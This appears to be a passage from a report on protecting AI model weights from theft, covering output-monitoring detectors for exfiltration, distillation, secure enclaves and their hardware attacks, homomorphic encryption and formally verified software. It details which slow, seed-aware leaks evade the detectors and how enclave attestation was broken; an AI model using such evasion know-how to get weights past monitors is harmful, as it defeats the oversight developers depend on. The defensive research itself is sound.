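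An honest server and the trusted one sometimes produce different tokens because of rounding differences. Rinberg and colleagues score each token by how likely an honest run was to produce it. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest model they tested, a thief trying to stay unnoticed could hide stolen data in less than 0.5% of the information in the answers, which slows the theft at least 200-fold. If a site sends 1 terabyte a day, stealing a 1-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one.

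The paper reports its false alarm rate inconsistently, as below 1% in the abstract and 0.01% in the main text. If the rate is per token, even 0.01% means 100 false alarms a second at a million tokens a second.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, deal with this by combining weak evidence from many answers. In their tests, 41–87% of harmless answers contained at least one token that differed from the trusted server's. Most of these mismatches happened where two tokens were nearly tied. A mismatch where one token was clearly ahead is harder to blame on rounding, so the monitor looks for those. It starts with a score of 1, and after each answer it multiplies the score by

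1 + *λ*(*A* − *q*)

Here *A* is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, *q* is a cautious upper estimate of how often harmless answers contain one, and *λ* is a stake that the monitor sets using only earlier answers. On harmless traffic, this factor averages at most 1, so the score doesn't grow on average. Ville's inequality (1939) then limits the chance that the score ever reaches 200 to at most 1 in 200. There is up to another 0.5% chance that *q* is too low, so the probability of even one false alarm stays below 1%, however long the monitor runs. The full detector averages seven such scores, each with a different threshold for "suspicious".

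When the thief did not know the seed, the detector caught the attack in all 1,000 simulated runs on each of four open models, after a median of 6 to 14 answers, and it raised no false alarms. An alarm based on single tokens, adapted from the 2025 work, missed all of these attacks and went off on all the harmless traffic.

A thief who knows the seed can choose to tamper only where tokens are nearly tied, and the detector missed some slow leaks of this kind. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it caught none within 250 answers, even at the fastest rate tested, about 0.03 bits per token. On OLMoE, it caught fewer than 2% even at the highest rate. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, and they produced more harmless mismatches for a thief to hide among. On Qwen3-32B, which uses all its weights, the detector caught every leak at 0.026 bits per token but only about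 6% at 0.010.

These leaks are too slow for most bulk theft. At a million tokens a second, 0.03 bits per token amounts to 30,000 bits a second. Stealing the example model at 1.15 bits per weight would take nearly two and a half years, even if the thief could tamper with and collect every answer. If the 160-fold projection is right, the theft would take only about 11 weeks. Outflow limits do little to protect small secrets. A 256-bit encryption key would leak in fewer than 9,000 tokens, and many algorithmic insights fit in small files.

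A thief with access to the servers can also run the model there without copying it. Greenblatt thinks this is probably much less bad than losing the weights but could still cause huge problems.

### Distillation

The main objection to outflow limits is that a rival may not need the weights, because it can copy a model's abilities by training on the model's answers, which is called distillation. In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published an advisory titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies accuse six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and say the Chinese government is probably aware of it. They consider distillation the core of these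 companies' development strategy, and report that Moonshot AI used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3.

An outflow limit is almost useless here. A billion tokens take up about 2 gigabytes, a thousandth of the size of the 2-terabyte model, and would pass through a 10-megabit-per-second cap in less than half an hour. Any cap low enough to block that much text would also keep customers from using the model. According to the agencies, the companies also spread their requests over many accounts, cloud providers and resellers, so no single provider sees the whole campaign.

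Still, Brown and colleagues note that distilled models typically perform significantly worse than the model they imitate. The imitator also needs its own chips and training programme, and sees only the answers that the developer's safeguards allow. Distillation also requires access to the model. If a developer keeps its best model for internal research, outsiders have no answers to collect, and the cap protects the model about as well as calculated.

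Developers can make a commercial model's answers less useful for training other models. Anthropic summarises a model's reasoning before showing it to customers. For Fable 5, it also has a smaller model paraphrase much of the text that appears between the steps of a longer task. Anthropic tested these measures by training other models on the resulting transcripts. ai.rud.is reports that the measures clearly reduced the benefit to an imitator in coding and cyberattack skills, but the results in biology were mixed. Anthropic describes the defences as "not yet highly robust" against people who try to get around them.

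The agencies recommend watching for suspicious accounts and usage, subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, and sharing intelligence between companies. Intelligence is the easiest of these to share. If one company identifies a reseller or network behind a campaign, the others can look for it with little effort, and together they may recognise a campaign that each sees only in part. Methods for altering answers are harder to share, because distillers already test the quality of what they receive to detect such countermeasures, and a published method would help them filter out the altered answers. Each company also has to avoid giving worse answers to honest customers it suspects by mistake.

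### What other developers can reuse

Much of the research on outflow limits is already public. Rinberg and colleagues released code for compressing answers and for verifying them, and Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues published their detector's formulas and proof. Keri Warr, who works at Anthropic, is an author of all three papers, so at least one developer is letting its competitors benefit from this work. The limiting device also suits a shared design, since it would do the same job at every site. The SL5 draft describes what the device must achieve but not how to build it.

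Brown and colleagues recommend another reusable method, a hidden watermark in the weights that lets the owner recognise a stolen copy. They found it cheap and reasonably hard to remove. Each developer would need its own secret mark, and the mark would help only after the theft.

Every developer has to do the rest for itself. It must trace all the data that leaves its machines, including answers, logs and backups, and then choose a cap that fits its model and traffic. If it checks answers, it needs trusted servers and must calibrate the detector for each model and the software that runs it. It may have to recalibrate after a software update, or even after a change in the questions customers ask. It also needs staff who can respond before a thief finishes, and physical security that prevents anyone from carrying a disk out of the building.

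A developer that keeps its best model in-house could probably set a strict cap on outgoing data without giving up much computing power, and its main expenses would be engineers' time and the site. If it also sells access to that model to millions of people, it needs a looser cap and has to pay for the checking, and others can still copy some of the model's abilities through distillation.

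## Secure enclaves and computing on encrypted weights

A secure enclave is an isolated area of a processor whose contents the rest of the machine, including the operating system, cannot read. It is meant to keep model weights unreadable to a thief who has taken over a developer's servers, whereas an outflow limit slows the thief down. Encrypting weights on a disk or a cable is easy, but a processor normally has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. On an ordinary server, anyone who controls the operating system can then read the decrypted weights in memory. Chip makers sell secure enclaves as "confidential computing".

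### From encrypted file to running model

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out a design for running finished models in enclaves. Pattern Labs is a security company that now calls itself Irregular. The design works roughly like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and puts the file in ordinary cloud storage. The key goes to a key service, a program that holds keys and uses them only under fixed rules.
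2. A server starts an enclave with a small program inside, the loader, which only loads a model and runs it. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the loader.
3. The enclave sends the key service an attestation, a report that contains the fingerprint and a newly made public key. The hardware signs the report with a secret key of its own.
4. The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the approved one. If both are right, it encrypts the weights' key so that only this enclave can decrypt it, and sends it over.
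5. The loader decrypts the weights inside the enclave and passes them, encrypted again for the journey, to the GPUs, the specialised chips that do most of the calculation.

The whole procedure depends on the signature in step 3. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, each Blackwell GPU has a private signing key, fused into the silicon at the factory, that no software can read. NVIDIA's attestation service checks the GPU's report together with one from the CPU, the server's main processor. This check usually happens once, at start-up, so it doesn't add to the time a customer waits for an answer.

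The CPU needs its own enclave because, as Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) points out, the CPU process handles both the user's text and the model's weights unencrypted. If only the GPU had an enclave, the weights would pass through an exposed machine before they were protected. Hazy Research is a Stanford group that built a private chat system on NVIDIA's H100, the first GPU with confidential computing.

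Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the links between GPUs out of their design. When a model is too large for one GPU, those links carry data that also needs protection. NVIDIA's Blackwell servers can encrypt this data across up to eight GPUs.

### Who still has to be trusted

An enclave that works as intended shuts out the cloud company's administrators, the operating system, other customers on the same machine, and the hypervisor (the software that divides one machine among several customers). It can also shut out the developer's own staff. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that for the most dangerous models, the developer might also train inside an enclave, so that no employee ever has direct access to readable weights. Otherwise, unencrypted copies exist before step 1, and the developer has to find and destroy them all.

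The developer still has to trust the companies that design the CPU and the GPU, whoever runs the attestation service, and the people who write the loader and set the key service's rules. In one of Pattern Labs and Anthropic's examples, an attacker takes over the developer's administrator account on Amazon Web Services and edits those rules to grant themselves access. The attacker can then decrypt the weights without touching the enclave.

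A developer can avoid that risk by running the key service on its own machine, but then it has to build a service that checks attestations correctly, which is hard. RAND's recommendations for SL4 and SL5 effectively require a third option, in which the key service runs inside the enclave and the key never leaves it. Some current enclaves have no permanent storage, so the developer has to keep one running all the time or lose the key.

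The loader is less of a problem, at least in principle, because it contains no secrets, so the developer can let the cloud company and even customers read its source code. If the build is reproducible, each of them can compile the code and check that the result matches the approved program. A flaw in the loader, or in any other software inside the enclave, could still leak the weights. After fixing such a flaw, the developer also has to stop the old version from receiving keys, or an attacker can start that version instead.

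### One design for every developer

Enclaves are the clearest case of a one-off cost that several projects can share. Few AI developers could afford to design a processor just to protect their weights. With enclaves they don't have to, because NVIDIA designs the GPU's protections once and sells them to everyone who buys the chip, and Intel and AMD do the same for the CPU.

Organisations other than AI developers can provide most of the demand for confidential computing hardware. VentureBeat reports that, in a survey by the research firm IDC and an industry group, the Confidential Computing Consortium, 18% of organisations already used confidential computing in production and another 57% were running pilots. A bank that wants to hide customer records from its cloud provider helps pay for the same hardware that protects a model's weights.

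Some of the remaining work is also reusable, because a well-designed loader can run many different models. NVIDIA offers a reference architecture, built partly from open-source components, for running encrypted models on servers whose operating system the developer doesn't trust. Each developer still has to run its own key service, approve new versions of the loader and control who can change the rules.

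A flaw in a shared design affects everyone who uses it, and enclaves have had many flaws. A timeline on the website Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp, a 2023 attack that was the first to defeat the integrity protection of AMD's enclaves using software alone. Two attacks on Intel's enclaves, TDXdown and Heckler, followed in 2024, as did HyperTheft, which extracted model weights. In February 2025 Google disclosed a weakness in how AMD processors check their own internal code that let an attacker load malicious code beneath the enclave.

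Outsiders also have trouble checking the GPU part. A customer can turn the protection on with a single command, but finding out what that command does is much harder. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) describes proprietary components, undocumented functions and a complicated interaction between CPU and GPU. The researchers, from IBM and Ohio State University, had to piece together how NVIDIA's system works.

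Whether sharing an enclave design is worse overall depends on whether the main concern is a theft from any one developer or thefts from all of them. Suppose any design has a 10% chance (an invented figure) of a serious flaw that a hostile state finds before defenders do. If three developers use three independent designs, there is a 27% chance that at least one loses its weights and a 0.1% chance that all three do. With one shared design, both chances are 10%. If the theft of a single frontier model would cause most of the harm, the shared design is safer in this example. In reality, a state would spend more on attacking a design that protects everybody, though more researchers would also look for its flaws.

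Large developers use several kinds of chip, which limits how much they gain from securing any one of them. elsiejang1's newsletter essay *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* notes that Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, lacked support for confidential computing, and that a model's weights are only as safe as the least protected chip that runs them.

### The loss of speed

Almost all of the slowdown comes from moving data into, out of and between the chips, since the calculation inside a GPU runs at nearly full speed. The most detailed measurements are in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), which reports tests of the same models on a server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs, with the protection on and then off. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, a company that, judging by its name, has a commercial interest in the slowdown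 being small.

Sending one instruction from the CPU to a GPU took about 16 microseconds with the protection on and 3.5 with it off. A common program for running language models sent about 185 instructions for each step of generating text, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5. A model with 9 billion weights slowed from 1,772 tokens a second to 1,179, a loss of a third. Another popular program lost 34–39% of its speed, mainly because the GPU sat idle while each finished token travelled back to the CPU.

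Software changes that bundled the instructions together and moved the copying into the background cut this loss to below 1% on a single GPU. NVIDIA is working with the maintainers of open-source programs to build in similar changes, which would let every developer who uses these programs get back about a third of its computing power.

Traffic between GPUs is harder to fix because encryption slows every byte by about the same amount. Asad and Grunseid measured a 1.5% loss of speed when they ran MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion weights, on four GPUs, and about 3% on eight. The loss is smaller when answers are longer, because most of the traffic comes from reading the question. With 1,024-token questions on eight GPUs, the loss was about 14% for 256-token answers but only 1% for 2,048-token answers.

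When NVIDIA tested its newer B300 GPUs with a model of 397 billion weights, throughput fell by between 1% and 7.5%. The company advertises 98% of normal performance, but the average loss across its 14 settings was just under 4%. On the older H100, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that requests took about 21% longer with one small model and 27–30% longer with another.

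| Hardware and task | Overhead | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One H100, two small models | 21–30% longer waits | *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* |
| One B200, standard software | 34–39% less throughput | Asad and Grunseid |
| One B200, improved software | Under 1% less throughput | Asad and Grunseid |
| Four or eight B200s, improved software | About 1.5% or 3% less throughput | Asad and Grunseid |
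| B300 server | 1–7.5% less throughput | NVIDIA |
| Eight B200s, training with 16-bit numbers | 11–13% more time | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s, training with 8-bit numbers | 24% more time | Asad and Grunseid |

Secure enclaves slow training because the GPUs constantly exchange intermediate results. On a one-gigawatt data centre that costs $8.5 billion a year, a 3% overhead wastes about $255 million a year, and a 12% overhead about $1 billion. Developers can probably tolerate the smaller loss, but they would notice the larger one.

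The slowdown for a frontier training run could be greater still, because nobody in these tests trained a model on more than one server. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describe AI data centres as having fast links that join GPUs within a rack and a separate network that joins the racks. With the protection on, data moving between a B200 and the network that joins the racks has to pass through the CPU, at about 10 gigabytes a second per GPU.

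In the training test, a model with 41 billion weights took about 14 seconds per step without protection. One set of updates for that model, at two bytes per weight, is 82 gigabytes. Eight GPUs would need roughly a second to send it out of the server and another second to bring the combined updates back in. That would add about 14% to the step time, on top of the 13% already measured, unless the developer can keep the GPUs calculating during the transfers.

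Newer hardware should help. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin system encrypts the links across a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, so more traffic can stay on the fast links. A forthcoming industry standard, TDISP, would let GPUs and network cards join the enclave directly and skip the detour. In *Confidential AI Solutions*, NVIDIA promises performance on Rubin "comparable to unencrypted models". No independent measurements of Rubin or AMD's competing accelerators seem to be public yet.

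### Enclaves in use

Apple has run one of the best-known enclave-style systems, Private Cloud Compute, since 2024. When a request is too demanding for an iPhone, the phone sends it to servers built on Apple's own chips. Apple publishes the software for these servers, and the phone encrypts each request so that only a server running a published version can read it. The servers are designed to keep no user data after they answer. The system is meant to protect users' data from Apple rather than Apple's models from spies, but attestation works in much the same way for both. Other developers would find the whole system harder to copy than the basic idea, because Apple designs the chips, the servers and the phones.

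The AI company Cohere sells a similar kind of privacy on standard hardware. According to Cohere's *Security Model*, its Model Vault Encrypted product aims to keep customers' text unreadable to the infrastructure provider, the model's supplier and Cohere itself. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that Intel's attestation service checks the enclave. The customer therefore relies on Intel instead of those three parties.

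Anthropic wants to use enclaves for its weights as well as its users' data. When it announced the design with Pattern Labs in *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, it said it was "researching and building" the technology, but it did not say that Claude runs this way.

Two products from autumn 2026 are aimed more directly at protecting weights. On 21 October, NVIDIA introduced Confidential Bare Metal, which lets frontier developers run models on dedicated servers that belong to other companies (Sina, *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据*, 2026). This could matter a great deal to developers who rent computing power from many suppliers of uneven quality. OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest is an open standard that ties a model's weights to a list of approved hardware. Pogorelec notes in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) that the public demonstration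 used made-up attestation data rather than data from real chips.

### Physical attacks for under $1,000

Makers of commercial enclaves assume that the attacker doesn't have physical access to the machine. The attackers in RAND's top classes have that access or can bribe a technician who does. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published the TEE.fail attack, which shows how much the security of enclaves depends on that assumption.

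To carry out TEE.fail, an attacker must open the server and fit a device between the processor and its memory. SecurityWeek puts the cost of the parts at under $1,000, while earlier estimates for such equipment ran to about $170,000. TEE.fail works on DDR5, the memory used in the latest Intel and AMD servers, whereas two similar attacks from the same autumn, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on the older DDR4.

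TEE.fail exposed attestation keys, the secrets that a processor uses to sign its reports. With such a key, an attacker can make an unprotected machine look like a genuine enclave. TEE.fail could also defeat attestation for NVIDIA's GPUs, because NVIDIA's system relies on the CPU's enclave. A key service that accepts any genuine-looking chip would then give the attacker the key that decrypts the weights. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping a list of approved machines whose locations they know, and accepting only those.

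Neither Intel nor AMD intends to fix the problem, according to SC Media. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) explains that physical attacks are outside the scope of the company's enclave technology. That position is defensible for a company whose customers mostly worry about hackers and nosy administrators. But SL5 assumes an attacker with up to $1 billion to spend, who could easily afford the $1,000 of electronics this attack requires.

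So an enclave on current hardware still needs guards, cameras and a secure building around it, and each project has to pay for its own. The enclave does make the guards' job easier, because no one can carry out this kind of attack over the network. If the enclave has no other flaws, a thief has to get someone into the building.

### Chips that resist tampering

The SL5 draft standard (Thiergart et al.) calls for a GPU that protects itself even if an attacker controls the CPU or has physical access to the GPU. No chip on the market does this. Blackwell's memory isolation and its checks on which code may run depend on the CPU's enclave, and NVIDIA, too, excludes physical attacks from its threat model.

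Under the draft standard, the GPU would control access to its own memory. Encrypted weights would pass through the CPU, which would never have the key. Before decrypting anything, the GPU would cut off the CPU's access to the relevant memory, and it would restore access only after encrypting the results. An attack like TEE.fail would be less useful because the CPU's memory would hold no readable weights and the GPU's attestation would no longer depend on the CPU.

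A GPU that protects its own memory still takes instructions from the CPU, so an attacker who controls the CPU might combine several permitted operations in an order that leaks the weights. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for Huawei's Ascend AI chips, does not require trusting the CPU at all. The chip's built-in software checks that operations arrive in an approved sequence. Thiergart and colleagues also suggest a method that needs no help from chip makers. The developer merges many small operations into a few large ones and verifies that none of them can leak data, alone or in combination. This takes more engineering, and it isn't clear that it would work for every kind of research.

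Tamper protection defends a chip against someone who opens it. Sensors detect the intrusion, and the chip erases its secrets before the intruder can read them. The small devices that banks use to store encryption keys have worked this way for decades. A GPU is much harder to protect because the readable weights are spread across its calculating cores and memory. A sealed casing full of sensors also has to let out the GPU's heat, and NVIDIA let each B300 in its test draw up to 1,100 watts. Nevo points out that the US government has relevant technology it hasn't released, so part of the research may already exist.

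Hardware takes years to change. NVIDIA filed patents on GPU confidential computing in 2021, according to Gu and colleagues, and the first GPU to offer it shipped in 2023. Encryption across a full rack arrived with Rubin in 2026. If NVIDIA began designing a tamper-resistant GPU today and needed the same two years, the first chips would ship at the end of 2028. Filling data centres with them would take longer, so this schedule barely fits the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029. Two years is probably also too short an estimate, because companies usually file patents partway through a design project.

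Thiergart and colleagues advise developers to approach chip makers while a new chip is still being designed. A small developer has little influence over NVIDIA's plans, but several developers asking for the same feature might have a lot. If they succeed, developers that took no part in the negotiations can also buy chips with that feature.

### Calculating without decrypting

Homomorphic encryption would let a developer run its model on hardware it doesn't trust. The hardware would calculate with encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted result, so the weights would never be readable in the data centre, even to an intruder who took the servers apart.

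A toy version shows the principle. Choose a secret key *s*, say 7. To encrypt a number *m*, pick a random number *a* and a small error *e*, and compute

*b* = *a* × *s* + 100 × *m* + *e*

The encrypted number is the pair (*a*, *b*). Encrypting 3 using *a* = 12 and *e* = 2 gives (12, 386). Encrypting 4 using *a* = 5 and *e* = −1 gives (5, 434). Someone without the key can add the two pairs to get (17, 820) without learning that the numbers were 3 and 4. The owner of the key subtracts 17 × 7 from 820 to get 701, rounds to 700 and divides by 100 to get the answer, 7.

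Anyone could break this version by guessing *s*. Real schemes use long lists of numbers in place of *a* and *s*, and the small errors make the key extremely hard to work out. But the errors grow with every addition and much faster with every multiplication, and once they get too large the answer rounds to the wrong number. In 2009 the computer scientist Craig Gentry showed how to shrink the errors again without decrypting anything, which made calculations of any length possible. This step, called bootstrapping, is one of the main reasons homomorphic encryption is slow.

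Most research on encrypted language models protects the user's text and leaves the weights readable. Protecting the weights is harder because every intermediate result after the model's first layer depends on the encrypted weights and is therefore encrypted too. The server then has to multiply encrypted numbers by each other instead of by ordinary numbers, which takes more time and adds more error.

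The developer would hold the key and use it to decrypt the answers, preferably on a small, isolated device away from the data centre. That would be the obvious device to attack, and an outflow limit does little to protect something as small as a key. An attacker who controlled the servers could also send the device pieces of the encrypted weights disguised as answers. The device would need its own cap on how much it decrypts, or the developer could split the key among several devices that must be used together to decrypt anything. Either way, the developer would have to guard a few small machines very well instead of tens of thousands of GPUs.

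The obstacle to homomorphic encryption is speed. In a 2025 footnote, Pattern Labs and Anthropic dismissed it as not mature enough for the scale and performance that AI models need. Research systems running on GPUs take very roughly 100 seconds to produce one token from a model with 8 billion weights, even with the weights left unencrypted. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, a single B200 produced about 11,000 tokens a second from an unencrypted model of that size while serving 64 requests at once. The encrypted version is therefore about 1.1 million times slower. Some of that gap comes from comparing older GPUs with newer ones, so it could be nearer 100,000 times.

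Specialised chips could reduce the slowdown. In 2021 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, chose four teams for a programme called DPRIVE, which aimed to bring encrypted calculation to within a factor of ten of normal speed. Intel demonstrated its chip from the programme, Heracles, in early 2026. It performs the encryption's basic operations up to about 5,000 times as fast as one of Intel's server CPUs. But GPUs are already about 200 times as fast as CPUs at this work, so Heracles may be only about 25 times as fast as the GPU systems. If that advantage carried over to language models, the slowdown would fall to a factor of about 45,000.

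The slowdown still has to fall by log₁₀(*S* / *A*) factors of ten, where *S* is the current slowdown and *A* is the multiple of its normal computing bill that a developer would pay.

| Computing bill the developer accepts | Factors of ten missing with GPUs | Factors of ten missing with a chip like Heracles |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times normal (10% overhead) | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| 2 times normal | 5.7 | 4.3 |
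| 10 times normal (DPRIVE's goal) | 5.0 | 3.6 |

The last row shows that even complete success for DPRIVE wouldn't make this affordable. A developer with a $10 billion computing budget would need $100 billion to do the same work. These estimates are also generous, since they ignore the extra computation required by encrypting the weights. They cover only running a finished model, and training one would be even slower.

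If better chips and algorithms together made encrypted computation ten times faster every two years, which would be very fast progress, reaching a 10% overhead would take about nine years. A mathematical shortcut could bring that forward, but developers can't plan around one. Encrypting only the most sensitive part of a model doesn't help much. With a 45,000-fold slowdown, encrypting just two millionths of the calculation would add about 10% overhead.

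## Safer software, and AI that finds flaws for both sides

Secure enclaves and outflow limits both depend on software. A flaw in the loader or the key service can let a thief take what the hardware was supposed to protect. Companies mostly deal with flaws by patching, which means someone has to find the flaw, the program's maker has to write a fix, and everyone who runs the program has to install it. This works badly against a state, which can keep using a zero-day for as long as nobody else finds it.

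Developers can also try to remove flaws before anyone runs the program. They can write it in a language that rules out a common kind of flaw, prove mathematically that it does what it should, or have a machine search it for flaws. Rewriting and proof used to take so much skilled labour that few companies tried them on more than a small part of their software. With AI, both take much less labour, and searching for flaws has become easier for attackers as well as defenders.

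### Languages that rule out memory errors

Most operating systems, browsers and hardware drivers are written in C and C++, which let a program write to almost any part of its own memory. Suppose a program sets aside 100 bytes for a username and an attacker sends 200. If the programmer forgot to check the length, the extra bytes overwrite whatever comes next in memory, which may include the address of the next instruction. The attacker can then make the program run any code they choose. Microsoft estimated in 2019 that about 70% of the security flaws it fixed each year were memory errors of this general kind.

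Rust, a newer language, prevents these memory flaws. Its compiler (the program that turns source code into something a processor can run) rejects code that might use memory the program has already given up. It also adds checks that halt the program if it tries to write past the end of a block. Google reported in November 2025 that Android contained about 5 million lines of Rust, in which it had found one potential memory flaw, caught before release. Its historical rate for C and C++ was closer to 1,000 per million lines. There has been more time to find flaws in the older code, which makes Rust look somewhat better by comparison, but this could hardly account for a difference of thousands of times.

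Some low-level work, such as controlling hardware directly, requires code marked "unsafe", which Rust's compiler can't fully check for memory errors. The programmer has to make sure that code is safe. Rust also doesn't prevent logic errors. If a key service gives the key to the wrong person because its rules are wrong, rewriting it in Rust with the same rules won't fix the problem.

Google got its results mainly by writing new code in Rust, but most of the world's existing C code has not been replaced. In 2024 DARPA, the Pentagon agency that funded the encryption chips, announced a programme called TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust) to automate the conversion. C code often doesn't specify how long a block of memory is or which part of the program is responsible for it, and safe Rust requires both. Older tools avoid the problem by marking nearly all the Rust they produce as unsafe, which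 leaves the flaws in place. DARPA wants translations as good as a skilled Rust programmer would write, and is combining language models with software that analyses how a program uses its memory.

Companies are already using AI to rewrite large programs in Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code outside a browser, from the Zig language to Rust. One engineer supervising Claude converted its roughly 535,000 lines in 11 days. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot coding agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months, according to the newsletter Engineer's Codex in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (November 2026). One engineer did most of the work with support from a team, and put the AI bill at about $120,000, or 15 cents a line. The engineer guessed that the job would once have taken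 a whole team a year or two.

Both companies had reasons to make the work look easy, since Anthropic owns Bun and GitHub sells Copilot. But even if the true cost were ten times higher, a medium-sized company could now afford a rewrite that nobody would have considered in 2023.

These cases were also favourable because a working program already existed. An AI agent can run the old and new versions on the same inputs, compare the results and fix any differences. This makes it easy to check the behaviour that the tests cover, but attackers look for flaws that the tests miss. A faithful translation also copies the original's logic errors. For an AI developer, the best candidates for rewriting are probably programs that handle outside data, such as those that unpack images or read network traffic, because memory errors there are very useful to attackers.

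### Proving that a program is correct

Formal verification goes further than testing or a safer language by proving that a program meets its specification for every possible input, including ones nobody has thought of. Somebody first writes the specification, which defines exactly what the program must do. For an outflow limiter, the requirement might be that no more than *R* bits ever leave in any one second. A person or an AI then writes the proof, and a small, well-studied program called a proof checker checks every step.

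The proof shows only that the software meets its specification, which may leave something out. If the specification caps the contents of each message but not the address label in front of it, a limiter could pass its proof and still let a thief smuggle out weights in the labels. The proof also assumes that the hardware behaves as described. In 2018, researchers disclosed the Spectre and Meltdown attacks, which extract secrets from side effects of the way processors run instructions early to save time. An ordinary proof about a program's source code doesn't cover those side effects, or an attacker who connects $1,000 of electronics to the memory bus.

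The best-known example is seL4, a kernel (the innermost part of an operating system, which controls what every other program may do). Klein and colleagues proved in *seL4* (2009) that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C matched its specification. Writing the kernel took about 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, with 9 spent on general tools and 11 on seL4 itself. It ran to about 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of C. The researchers expected the proof for a similar kernel to take only 6 person-years the next time.

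They also listed their assumptions, including that the compiler, the hardware and a few hundred lines of hand-written low-level code were correct. Later work extended the proof to the compiled program on some processors, which removed the need to trust the compiler there.

At 11 person-years per 8,700 lines, verifying a program the size of Bun would take nearly 700 person-years. This is why formal verification remained limited to aircraft, railways, a few military systems and small pieces of cryptography.

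In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of AI agents wrote in 11 days under one researcher. The company describes the work in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026). According to the theorem, no three positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor proved it in the 1990s using large parts of modern number theory, and a machine-checked proof has to spell out nearly every step of that.

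| Work | Size | Effort | What the result guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 proof (2009) | 8,700 lines of C | About 20 person-years, including tools | The code meets its specification, if the assumptions hold |
| Bun rewrite (2026) | 535,000 lines of Zig | 11 days, one engineer and Claude | No memory errors outside "unsafe" code |
| GitHub rewrite (2026) | Over 800,000 lines of Rust | About 3.5 months, one engineer with a team, $120,000 of AI use | No memory errors outside "unsafe" code |
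| Fermat's Last Theorem (2026) | One theorem | 11 days, one researcher and dozens of agents | The theorem is true |

### From Fermat to a data centre

In *The Defender's Window*, an August 2026 post, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expects skill at mathematics to carry over to software. He writes that OpenAI's models are "incredible at mathematical proofs", which can be used to verify software's security in a way that has "proven intractable for humans". Humans have managed it for small programs such as seL4, but he is right that it has been intractable for large ones.

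There are good reasons to expect AI's skill at mathematical proofs to transfer to software. The same kind of checker verifies both, so an AI gets the same immediate, reliable signal about whether a step works. Software proofs are also mostly long and tedious rather than deep. The seL4 team spent years proving thousands of small facts, such as that a certain list never contains the same item twice, and dozens of AI agents running around the clock seem well suited to that work. Nobody has to trust the agents, because the checker rejects any invalid proof.

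The most common objection is that mathematicians know exactly what they want to prove, whereas nobody has written down what most software is supposed to do. Fermat's theorem fits on one line, while the top-level specification of seL4 took 4,900. But writing that specification took only about four person-months, a tiny share of the total work. If AI cut the work on the seL4-specific proof a hundredfold, the proof would take about six weeks, and the proof and specification together would take about half a year. The bigger problem is that a specification may be wrong. A proof checker can't catch such errors, so someone who understands the system and its attackers has to read every line.

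Proofs also have to be maintained, because a developer's engineers change their systems every day and each change can break part of the proof. When the seL4 team added one far-reaching feature, they changed less than 5% of the code but needed about a person-year to verify the change. AI may help most here, because repairing an existing proof is easier than writing a new one, and agents can start as soon as an engineer saves a change.

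Everything underneath the developer's own code is harder to verify. The Linux kernel alone has about 40 million lines, and the GPU's protections run on proprietary software, which a developer can't verify if it isn't allowed to read the code. Even verifying open code requires a mathematical description of how a modern server behaves, with dozens of processor cores changing the same memory at once. The original seL4 proof covered a kernel running on a single core.

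Verification has nevertheless reached commercial data centres. In December 2025 Amazon's cloud division announced the Nitro Isolation Engine, which it said it had formally verified. This small component keeps customers' workloads apart on servers that use Amazon's new Graviton5 processor. Amazon pays for the proof once, and every customer on those servers benefits. But the announcement concerned general-purpose processors, not the chips that train frontier models. No AI developer seems to have published a comparable proof for the software that protects its model weights.

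Developers could start by verifying a small amount of code. If the loader, the key service and the outflow limiter together came to 20,000 lines (an invented figure), verifying them at the rate of the seL4-specific proof would take about 25 person-years, or $10 million at $400,000 a year for each specialist. That is a thousandth of the $10 billion computing budget in the earlier example, and it assumes 2009 productivity and no splitting of the cost among three projects. So the cost of proof can't be the main obstacle. Developers would first have to redesign their systems so that the safety of the weights depended on only those 20,000 lines, which would mean taking access and convenience away from researchers.

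AI makes proofs faster to produce and lets them cover more code. A company that replaces its software every six months can't use a proof that takes three years, but it can use one that takes two weeks. If developers can afford to verify 500,000 lines instead of 20,000, they don't have to fit everything important into such a small core.

### New code for AI workers

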